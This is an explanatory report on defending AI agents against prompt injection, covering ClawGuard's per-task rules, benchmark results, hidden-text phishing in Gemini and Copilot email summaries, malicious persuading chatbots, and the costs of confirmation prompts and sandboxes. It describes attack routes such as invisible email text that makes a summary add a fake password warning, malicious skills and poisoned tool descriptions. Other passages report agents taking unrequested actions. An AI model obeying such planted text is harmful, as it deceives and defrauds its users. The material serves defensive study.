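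Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ClawGuard* that CaMeL is incompatible with open-ended agents, which choose each tool as they go. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they accept that their patterns rule out some tasks. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because a stranger's message should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

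Sam's invoice task remains difficult because the agent has to read a stranger's request, find private material that matches it and send the result. Even in the dual LLM pattern, the model that drafts the reply receives both the stranger's text and the private material, so the stranger may get it to include more than Sam intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this in their case study of an email assistant. They argue from ten such case studies and do not measure attack success rates.

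### ClawGuard's rules for each task

ClawGuard keeps the agent open-ended and checks its actions against rules written for the task. Zhao and colleagues built it for OpenClaw, a program that lets people run an agent on their own computer.

1. Before the agent uses any tool, its model reads the user's request and drafts rules about which websites, files and commands the task needs.
2. The user reviews the draft and can change it.
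3. The software adds fixed rules, such as a ban on opening stored passwords, which the task's rules cannot override.
4. The software checks every tool call. It runs what the rules permit, blocks what they forbid, and asks the user about anything they do not mention.

The researchers tested five models from different companies. In AgentDojo, the attacks arrive in ordinary content such as emails. In Skill-Inject, they arrive in skills, which are instruction files that teach an agent a job and that users often download from strangers. In MCPTox, they arrive through tools from outside suppliers, for example in a tool's own description. The table shows the attack success rate without and with ClawGuard.

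| Model | AgentDojo | Skill-Inject | MCPTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.1% → 0% | 60.7% → 13.1% | 66.4% → 16.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.6% → 0% | 39.3% → 10.7% | 39.5% → 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5% → 0% | 40.5% → 11.9% | 38.1% → 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% → 0% | 29.8% → 6.0% | 35.6% → 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 1.2% → 0% | 9.6% → 0% |

ClawGuard helped every model that had room to improve, but the choice of model made at least as much difference. On both of the harder tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without ClawGuard resisted attacks better than GPT-5.4 did with it. Many of the Skill-Inject attacks that still worked didn't need a forbidden tool. For example, one skill told the agent to give certain websites a high score in a review.

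Zhao and colleagues measured how ClawGuard affected task completion on three other benchmarks, which cover web, operating-system and programming tasks. When every request for approval was refused, agents completed 87.4% as many tasks as they did without ClawGuard. When the user could approve up to three actions per task, the figure rose to 95.1%. Completion fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% without approvals, because these tasks involve many unfamiliar pages.

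The utility figure that matches the attack success rates in the table is 87.4%, not 95.1%, because the software refused every request for approval in the security tests. Agents complete more tasks when approvals are allowed, but a user might also approve an attack, and the tests did not measure how often that would happen.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Developers can no longer learn much about defences for the best models from AgentDojo's standard attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every one that Zhao and colleagues tried, without added defences. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had already found that a simple check between the agent and its tools achieved the lowest possible attack success rate on four public benchmarks. They saw this partly as a sign of faults in the benchmarks, including bugs, flawed measures of success and weak attacks.

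*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) added adaptive attacks to AgentDojo and a related benchmark, and tested ten defences against them. On an agent that used GPT-4o mini, five defences almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, but only Progent, which enforces permissions on tool calls, also held against the adaptive ones. PIGuard, a content filter, stopped every fixed attack on that agent, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

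This is good evidence for limiting an agent's tools rather than trying to recognize hostile text. It also somewhat weakens Xiang and colleagues' criticism of Progent. It doesn't refute that criticism, because the simulated attacker knew nothing about the model that revises Progent's permissions and learned only from whether earlier attempts had worked.

Adaptive attacks are not always stronger than the original ones. *APEX* (2026) reports that those from AutoDojo were little more effective when the agent used a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also shows why attack success rates should be read alongside utility. Under adaptive attack, a rival defence called StackOne let fewer attacks succeed, but largely because it rejected more tool use of every kind, including the user's own.

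### Who picks the tools?

OpenAI chose what Lockdown Mode removes long before any particular attacker wrote an email, so the email cannot affect the choice. In most per-task systems a model chooses. If r is the user's request and c is the catalogue of available tools with their descriptions, the permitted set is

S = f(r, c)

where f stands for the model's judgement. The tool filter and Shavit's plan both have this form. An attacker who can write only in the emails and pages that the agent reads later has no influence over S. An attacker who can get text into r or c does.

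Users can paste text into r. Pasted links create the same weakness in OpenAI's and Anthropic's address rules.

The catalogue is a larger problem because Shavit assumes that the tool descriptions are trustworthy. That is reasonable when one company supplies all the tools, but many users add tools and skills from strangers, and the MCPTox results show what hostile ones can do to an undefended agent. Zhao and colleagues examined 23,794 skills in a public collection and identified 283 as malicious or suspicious. When they tested these on agents with ClawGuard, about a third of the data thefts still succeeded against the weakest model. They attribute such failures partly to how the rules are drafted, because the same model that the skill is designed to deceive also drafts the rules.

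ClawGuard has two safeguards in case the model drafts bad rules. The first is the user's review, but the rules consist of file paths, domains and commands, which many people could not judge. The second is a set of fixed rules, which is a stronger safeguard because no model writes them. Anyone running an agent with downloaded skills would do well to put the most dangerous outbound channels under fixed rules and let the model decide only about the rest.

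Debenedetti and colleagues point out that if a user gives an agent several tasks in one conversation, hostile text from an early task could include an instruction to wait until a later task provides the tool the attack needs. Choosing new tools for each task does not prevent this, because the hostile text is still in the model's context. The software would have to start each task with an empty context, and the user would then have to repeat any earlier information the agent needed.

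A plan may also leave out a tool that the agent turns out to need, so developers want a way to add tools later. If the agent's own model could add them after reading hostile text, an attacker could use that text to get around the limit. Shavit gives the decision to a second model, which sees the request, the plan and the agent's tool calls but not what the tools returned. The second model allowed between 22% and 25% of the legitimate calls that the software had wrongly flagged, and none of more than 220 harmful ones. Each decision took about 3.6 seconds. The second model could still read an attacker's words if the agent copied them into a tool call, and Shavit did not test attacks designed to deceive it.

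Limiting an agent's tools is hardest when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user had specified. In some, the user named the action and all its details. In others, the user named the action but left the agent to find details, such as an amount, in a document. In the last group, the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and attacks succeeded far more often. If Sam asks the agent to handle whatever today's emails require, almost any tool might be necessary, so the software has no basis for removing any of them.

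Sam could split that job in two. An agent with no sending tool would first list the requests in each email. Sam would pick the ones to grant and type them as new tasks, and the software would choose tools for each task. The emails would then no longer directly determine the choice of tools, but the model that wrote the list would have read the emails and could describe a request misleadingly.

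## What an agent can still do with words alone

Suppose Sam's assistant can only read email and answer in plain text. It can't show a working link, load an image, open a page, send a message or pay. These limits end silent theft, in which an agent sends Sam's data away while Sam waits for an answer. But hostile text in an email can still lead the model to write a false answer, and the attack then depends on how Sam responds to it.

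| What hostile text might get the assistant to write | What Sam might then do |
|---|---|
| A false security warning with a phone number | Call the number and read out a login code |
| New bank details for a supplier | Pay the attacker |
| A summary that leaves out a bank's fraud alert | Fail to stop a theft in time |
| Praise for one product or job candidate | Choose it |

### The false warning in Gemini's summaries

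*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a demonstration that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI products. It used an email containing text that the recipient could not see, and needed no link or attachment. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini followed the hidden text and ended its summary with a warning, apparently from Google, that the recipient's Gmail password was no longer safe, along with a phone number to call.

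Google had published its list of defences for Gemini four weeks earlier. Its rules for images and links act on web addresses, so they don't cover a phone number in plain text. Users must also confirm some risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event, but writing a summary isn't one of them. Two other defences did apply. Google uses classifiers to look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and it surrounds outside text with reminders to the model to stick to the user's task. Google was still introducing the classifiers that June, so they may not have been running when the researcher tried the attack.

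Google said it was deploying updated safeguards and had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack (Knutsson, *Google AI email summaries can be hacked to hide phishing attacks*, 2025). It also said that it continually retrains its models, removes suspicious links and asks for confirmation (Android Authority, *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked*, 2025). Of these last three measures, only the retraining would help against a phishing phone number.

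A similar flaw appeared in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it in March. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* describes tests of three ways to summarise an email with Copilot. The Teams version was the most likely to add the attacker's false security alert, while the Outlook versions more often refused or ignored the hidden text. Permiso's demonstration used a link. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, that the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became once it appeared inside the assistant. Ahmeti's impression is plausible, but Permiso did not test the summaries on users.

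### Wrong numbers that have cost people money

False phone numbers in AI answers have already led to losses, though not through hidden text in emails. Android Authority reports that Alex Rivlin, a business owner, tried to book a cruise shuttle by calling a number that Google's AI answer gave for Royal Caribbean. Rivlin gave a credit card number to the person who answered, and charges followed. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* adds that an analyst and reporters from the Washington Post found that Google and ChatGPT also listed this number as the customer service line for other cruise companies.

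The scammers did not need to give the model any instructions, because a model may take a false phone number for the real one if it appears on enough websites and forums. The problem continued in 2026. In September, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that chatbots were sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. A month later, Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, described travellers who had lost thousands of dollars.

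In Rivlin's case, the AI only displayed a phone number. Rivlin made the call and gave out the card details, so a cap on an agent's spending would not have applied.

### Chatbots that ask for personal details

People also give information to the chatbot itself. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) combined three open models with four sets of instructions to make 12 chatbots, and randomly assigned 502 people to them. Participants knew only that the study was about the experience of talking to a chatbot. The researchers explained its real purpose afterwards.

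The table compares the four sets of instructions. Its last column covers 40 participants whose answers the researchers could confirm were false, mostly by comparing them with the recruitment company's records.

| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal details obtained | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Rarely asked for any | Fewest | 3 |
| Direct | Asked openly throughout | Most | 16 |
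| Helpful | Answered the user's question, then asked | About as many as the direct one | 17 |
| Friendly | Also sympathised, told stories and promised confidentiality | Fewer than the direct and helpful ones | 4 |

More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three prying chatbots disclosed something. Only 24% of people disclosed anything on a form that asked for the same kinds of information in return for a more personal conversation. Participants most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health problems. They trusted the friendly chatbot as much as the ordinary one.

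The person performed the final action by typing an answer. The chatbots needed no tools because the researchers ran them and could read everything. A stranger who plants text in Sam's email might make the assistant ask for Sam's date of birth, but if the assistant has no outlet for sending data, the answer stays in Sam's conversation, where the stranger can't read it. Removing outlets therefore works well against outsiders who want the assistant to ask questions for them, but it doesn't protect users from a company that runs a dishonest chatbot.

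These were small, older models, and the largest seemed to obtain the most, so a current model might obtain more. The participants were also paid to chat, which may have made them more talkative than usual.

### Persuasion and real donations

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants talked by text with a partner, typically for about ten minutes, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

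| Conversation partner | Participants | Increase in average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| One of 18 professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p |

The increases are relative to 341 people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, so they were a strong comparison. The AI's advantage was 14.7p, with a margin of error of about 3p.

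The AI had no access to the bonus, so participants decided on and made the donations themselves. The stakes were low, because the money was a small sum they had only just earned and the cause was a real charity. The result does not show that an AI could talk someone out of their savings. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to what they gave.

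In three related experiments, the researchers measured how much conversations changed people's opinions on British policies. AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims: the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A user whose assistant has picked up false information from a hostile email therefore can't count on spotting it by reading the answer carefully.

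### A week of conversation with a stranger

In romance-baiting, a scammer builds a victim's trust over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficked and forced to do it. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly through scripted text conversations that a model could take over.

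The researchers then tested how well a model could win trust. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a human and an AI, and believed both were human. The rules allowed only text, with no links, images or calls. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants to install it, compared with 18% for the human.

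Again, the person performed the final action. A link would have made installing the app easier, but many participants installed it without one. This is the most direct evidence that removing links does not stop a trusted partner from getting people to act.

The evidence that AI did better than a human is weaker. The percentages correspond to about ten and four people, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. Installing a harmless app is also a much smaller step than investing money, and the insiders said their organisations handed victims to senior staff when it was time to take the money. An attacker who gets one email into Sam's inbox would also rarely have a week to win Sam's trust.

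### Does an extra step protect people?

If an agent can pay, an attacker has to deceive only the model. If it can only write, the attacker has to deceive the model and then the user. Let p be the chance that an attack deceives the model, and q the chance that the user then does what the answer suggests. Removing the payment tool lowers the chance of a loss from p to

p × q

In the earlier example of an agent that attackers deceived 3% of the time, the expected loss was $6,000 a year. If only one user in ten followed the false advice, that loss would fall to $600.

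The user may also have several chances to stop. For a false warning to work, the user has to believe it, call the number and give their details to a stranger. If half the people who reach each step continue, q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

The experiments give this argument some support. More than half of the participants in the romance study did not install the app, even after a week of friendly conversation, and most people in most phishing tests do not click. By contrast, the undefended agent in the Silent Egress experiment contacted the attacker's server in 88% of runs. An extra step also gives a bank time to notice something wrong, as happened with the retired doctor in California, and it makes more work for the attacker, who needs someone to answer the phone.

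The opposing argument is that a trusted adviser can talk people through the extra steps. Someone who believes the warning has a reason to make the call, and the person who answers can address any remaining doubts. If 20% of users believe the warning and 90% of those remaining continue at each of the next two steps, q is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%. The two later steps then protect only about four users in every hundred.

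People may also use the pause to ask another AI. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* describes someone who stopped to check a suspicious email, only to have Google's AI say the address was legitimate. Willison (2024) describes an earlier case in which a man asked Meta's assistant about a scammer's phone number, and it told him the number belonged to Meta's support service. Both people paused, as supporters of removal hope users will, but the AI's answer made the scam look safer.

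An experiment could settle much of this by exposing two groups of users to the same hostile text, one with an agent that can pay and the other with an assistant that can only advise. Until someone runs it, any figure for q is a guess. But q was well below 100% in the romance study, even though the AI had a week to win people's trust, so removing an agent's ability to pay very probably prevents some harm.

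How much harm is prevented by restricting an agent's actions depends on what the attacker wants. An unexpected request to invest money gives people an obvious reason to hesitate. A false change to a supplier's bank details gives an employee much less reason, because they were going to pay the invoice anyway. In that case, it helps to add a step that doesn't involve the agent, such as calling the supplier on a number the company already had, or a waiting period at the bank.

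Removing an agent's ability to make payments can reduce the number of victims but leave each remaining victim in a worse legal position, because a payment that the user makes personally usually counts as authorised.

### Why measures that act on words are filters again

An agent's software can block a request to a web address without understanding the text that led to it, because the request has to pass through the software. It can't block a call that a user makes from their own phone, because that call doesn't pass through it. It can only examine the words that might lead the user to make the call, and has to recognise which are harmful.

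Figueroa suggests scanning Gemini's summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent language about security, and flagging or suppressing any matches. Phone numbers are easier to recognise than lies, but an attacker can write a number in an unusual way or tell the user to reply to the email instead. Removing every phone number would also remove legitimate ones, such as a plumber's. An allow-list of numbers from the user's contacts and an official directory would block fewer legitimate numbers, but the software would still have to recognise a number before it could check it.

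Developers can also mark text from outside sources. They can tag it for the model, but such tags had no effect on their own in the Silent Egress experiment. Figueroa proposes marking it for the reader too, by visually separating quoted material from the assistant's own text. This works well for exact quotations, which software can copy from the email into a box. Summaries are harder, because the model writes every sentence after reading the email, and ordinary software can't tell which sentences the attacker influenced. A second model could try, but like any filter, it could be wrong.

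The software could instead put the same notice on every summary of an outsider's email. This would be reliable because it requires no judgement, but it would help only if readers heeded it. Li and colleagues found that most people noticed nothing wrong even with a reminder beside every answer. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. A stricter approach would copy the rule that Singapore's banks adopted for links. If Google never delivered security warnings through Gemini's summaries, and told users so, any warning there would be a sign of fraud.

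Software can also delete invisible text before the model reads an email. This is worth doing because attackers must then write their instructions where the recipient could see them. But people often ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the whole email, and a scammer who simply states a false phone number doesn't need to hide it.

Filters that look for harmful language do badly when the language is friendly. Gressel and colleagues tested filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged between 1.6% and 18.8% of them, always for the wrong reason. One filter classed a kind remark about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. Meta's filter caught 97.6% of invented tax scams, which use threats and urgency, so its failure was specific to friendly scams. OpenAI's and Google's filters caught none of the tax scams, because they look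 mainly for abusive language, not fraud.

Attackers can also adapt to a filter. SecurityWeek reports that adaptive attacks had a higher success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) has automated attacks on Gemini because manual searches for weaknesses are slow, and Google uses the results for further training. Google can also block a known attack quickly with a fixed pattern, which Gavish counts among Google's deterministic defences. The pattern guarantees protection only against text that matches it, so a scammer whose phone number is blocked can get around it by using a new number.

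Some restrictions on words don't depend on recognising harm, such as limits on how much and how quickly the assistant writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its effect on opinions fell from about 14 percentage points to about 10. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. But those debaters were still persuasive, and users would dislike waiting a minute and a half for each reply. A false warning with a phone number also fits easily into a short message.

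A stricter option is to let the model choose only from fixed answers, as in the map-reduce pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. An assistant that can only sort each email into one of five folders cannot pass on a phone number or a change of bank details, though hostile text may still make it choose the wrong folder. The user would also have to read the emails, because the assistant could not summarize them.

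## What restrictions and confirmation prompts cost users

Most restrictions take something from the user, and so does confirmation, the main alternative to removal. The costs are of three kinds.

| Cost | With a restriction | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| A task becomes impossible | The agent cannot look up tonight's trains | The user refuses a harmless step that the task needed |
| A task becomes slower | The user pastes in the link to each chapter of a manual | The user approves each step |
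| The user does something riskier | The user turns the restriction off | The user clicks "always allow" |

A design can reduce one of these drawbacks but make another worse. Benchmark utility scores mostly measure the first, because simulated users don't get impatient and turn defences off.

### Tasks that become impossible

When a user turns on ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT may take tonight's train times from an old copy of the page, and it may not show a photograph of a plant that the user wants to compare with one in the garden. Deep Research is also unavailable, so the user can't ask it for a long report on pension plans.

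The old timetable could do Sam the most harm because yesterday's train times look just like today's, whereas Sam can see that a picture is missing and look elsewhere. Software that relies on stored pages could reduce this risk by showing when it saved each page.

When strict isolation fails, it can make the whole product unusable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version of Claude Cowork, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to most of the real one. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs, which is still subject to limits on file and network access. Cowork can now respond to the user and help find the fault when the virtual machine fails. Corporate customers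 also complained that their security software could not inspect the virtual machine, and the logs that Anthropic offers instead do not allow live monitoring.

There is little evidence of how much users mind losing functions. A journalist at The Next Web called the trade-off in Lockdown Mode significant, but was judging from the feature list. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people turn the mode on or later turn it off. When a company reverses a restriction, as with Cowork, that is better evidence that the restriction caused trouble, though it reflects the company's judgement and doesn't show how many users were affected.

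People may not miss some of the functions that restrictions remove. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. They were thinking mainly of coding agents, which rarely need access to email, so their answers are a poor guide to what users of an email assistant would accept.

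### Accessibility

The same restriction can burden some people much more than others. No published study appears to have measured how restrictions on agents affect disabled people, and OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode does not mention accessibility, so the likely effects have to be inferred from how each restriction works.

Someone with limited use of their hands may rely on an agent to operate websites that are hard to use with a keyboard or mouse. Turning off Agent Mode could leave them unable to use those websites, while other users would lose only a convenience. Responding to each confirmation prompt also takes them more effort. A blind person who uses a screen reader, software that reads the screen aloud, may lose little when pictures disappear. But if the assistant shows links as plain text, the screen reader may read out a long string of characters instead of a short label. Someone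 who finds text difficult may depend on the charts and pictures that a restriction removes.

Confirmation can also help disabled people. Under the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for accessible websites, sites that take payments should let users reverse, check or confirm what they submit, so that a mistake does not have serious consequences. An accessible agent might therefore need a confirmation step for purchases even if nobody attacked it.

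### Tasks that become slower

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that frequent prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

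Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how long approvals take. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in an imaginary day. Those who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on approvals, or about 8 seconds each. At that rate, 100 prompts a day would take about 13 minutes.

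Users probably lose more time when an agent is waiting for their approval than they do clicking on the prompts. If an agent needs an answer just after its user has gone to lunch, it may do nothing for an hour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who replaced the prompts with an automated check produced about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the people who chose the automated check may already have been the heaviest users.

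### How users get around restrictions

Many users of Claude Code bypass some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. At some point, 62% had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

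These figures come from records of what people did, so they are good evidence that workarounds are common, but they don't measure how much harm followed. Some of the users may have been working in an isolated environment where they had little to lose. Users who turn off prompts also aren't necessarily careless. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works.

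*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. These reports show what can go wrong, but people seldom write one when nothing has, so the numbers don't measure how risky it is to turn prompts off.

Restrictions that remove a function can also lead users to work around them. Someone in Lockdown Mode who needs a live web page can switch the mode off for that chat or use Codex instead, and someone who sees OpenAI's link warning can copy the address. Anthropic's automated check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, but users can leave the mode that uses the check or run the command themselves. No public figures show how often people do this, or how many switch to another company's less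 restricted product.

### How people answer prompts

Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic tested attention to permission prompts more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

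The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The fall during a session may have come partly from differences between testers, since people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing prompts, so it had an interest in the outcome. But even if people had refused three times as many dangerous commands, they would still have missed most of them. Adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people refused just six that the check allowed.

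Yan's participants who approved each action separately did much better, refusing 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Yan described every action in plain language, and 7 of the 18 actions were unrequested, so participants had frequent reason to refuse. They also accepted some unrequested actions much more often than others. Most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only about a fifth let it announce their trip publicly.

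When Salerno and colleagues asked people how they handle approval requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not be good judges of their own attention. Li and colleagues found that 75.3% of their participants were confident they could perceive AI risks, but hardly any of them identified the deception in the test. Technical experts were sometimes more susceptible than other people because they focused on how the agent worked and trusted its output. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent because participants took them as a sign of openness.

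### One malicious request in 10,000

Suppose that Sam's agent asks for approval 100 times a day, and that one request in 10,000 is malicious. Sam would meet a malicious request about once every

10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 days.

By then Sam would typically have seen thousands of harmless requests. Approving every request without reading it would have been right 99.99% of the time, so Sam would come to see reading them as a waste of effort. If the malicious request stole data silently, Sam would have no reason to change his or her mind.

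Sam's inattention might even be reasonable. At 8 seconds a request, reading all 10,000 would take about 22 hours. If Sam's time is worth $30 an hour, that is about $670 of work to catch one attack, assuming Sam recognises it. Reading them all would be worthwhile if the attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could cost Sam at most $50.

Attention can decline even when warnings are much less frequent and much more often justified. Vance et al. (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, asked people to download and rate phone apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do, and about a third of the apps asked for something risky. The 102 participants in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at first, but by the end, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%.

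Installing a risky app had no bad consequences in the experiment, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because other participants, who also faced no consequences but saw a warning that kept changing its appearance, still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning. Changing the design slows this process, but it might confuse people who rely on a familiar layout, and a screen reader would not convey a change of colour or animation.

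### Why some browser warnings work

The best evidence that people do heed warnings comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users. People continued past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. The study concluded that designers should not give up on warnings.

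People paid much less attention to the warnings that appear when a browser cannot confirm a site's identity. Firefox users continued past a third of these warnings and Chrome users past 70%. These warnings are often false alarms caused by a site's mistake, such as forgetting to renew a certificate. Phishing warnings, by contrast, are rare and appear because somebody has identified the site as dangerous. Chrome users who saw any phishing warnings saw about two over five weeks.

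An agent's routine permission requests are more like the identity warnings, because they are frequent and nearly always harmless, and they interrupt work the user wants to finish. This similarity supports OpenAI's reason for avoiding frequent link warnings. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt also advised designers to limit the number of warnings.

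The design of a warning affects how people respond, as does its frequency. When Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the safe choice more prominent, nearly 30 percentage points more people took it, although many still did not understand the danger. For some sites with especially sensitive data, Chrome offered no way to continue. These made up about a fifth of its identity warnings in the 2013 study, so Chrome was already letting users click through some warnings and blocking them at others.

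### Ask only about rare, irreversible actions

Developers can reserve confirmation prompts for the actions that matter most. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. The software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. If it rates harmless actions as dangerous, the user gets too many prompts, and if it rates a dangerous action as low-risk, the action goes ahead without one.

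Asking users to confirm every irreversible action works well for large payments and permanent deletions, which are infrequent and easy to identify. It works less well against data theft. A leak can't be undone, and any web request might leak data, so the software would have to ask before opening almost any new page.

Fewer prompts also don't guarantee better answers. Yan had some participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. With these rules, the number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11. But participants approved 67% of the prompts they saw about unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The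 groups also weren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for an action saw no prompts about it. Participants in every group said they felt in control, so that feeling is a poor measure of protection.

Anthropic has handed most of these decisions to its automated check. The check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. In an earlier test, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. An agent that takes 100 actions a day would be wrongly blocked about once every two and a half days, and it can usually try another way. However, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

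The reversal suggests that prompts were unpopular, though Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents work for longer. Individual users have also complained. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time". But Kai is a satisfied customer quoted in Anthropic's own publicity, which is weak evidence of what most users want. Even Kai goes back to approving actions manually when the work affects other teams.

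### Show exactly what the agent will do

A confirmation prompt is useful only if the user can judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products asked whether to allow an action without giving any context. Most prompts showed a single line of code. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, appeared with the least common kinds of request.

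Even a programmer may be unable to judge a line of code that starts another program, because the line doesn't show what that program does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. Anthropic decided it could not expect Cowork's users, many of whom don't write code, to judge commands at all.

A confirmation prompt meant to prevent data theft should show the exact data that would be sent and where it would go, as OpenAI's link warning does. Approving an email that Copilot has drafted takes little extra time, because people normally check an email before they send it. Asking for approval works badly for a large attachment or a hundred web requests, because the user would have to read too much.

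Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure does not show that they would notice an attack hidden in a plan.

### Give the agent a boundary

Software can also let an agent act freely inside a sandbox and block or ask the user about anything outside it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how this works in Claude Code. The operating system lets the agent change files only in certain folders, and all the agent's internet traffic goes through a separate program that allows connections only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret file it could read, and an agent that could change any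 file might be able to remove the network limit.

A restriction can save users time. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, though the company's engineers may work differently from its customers. The figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

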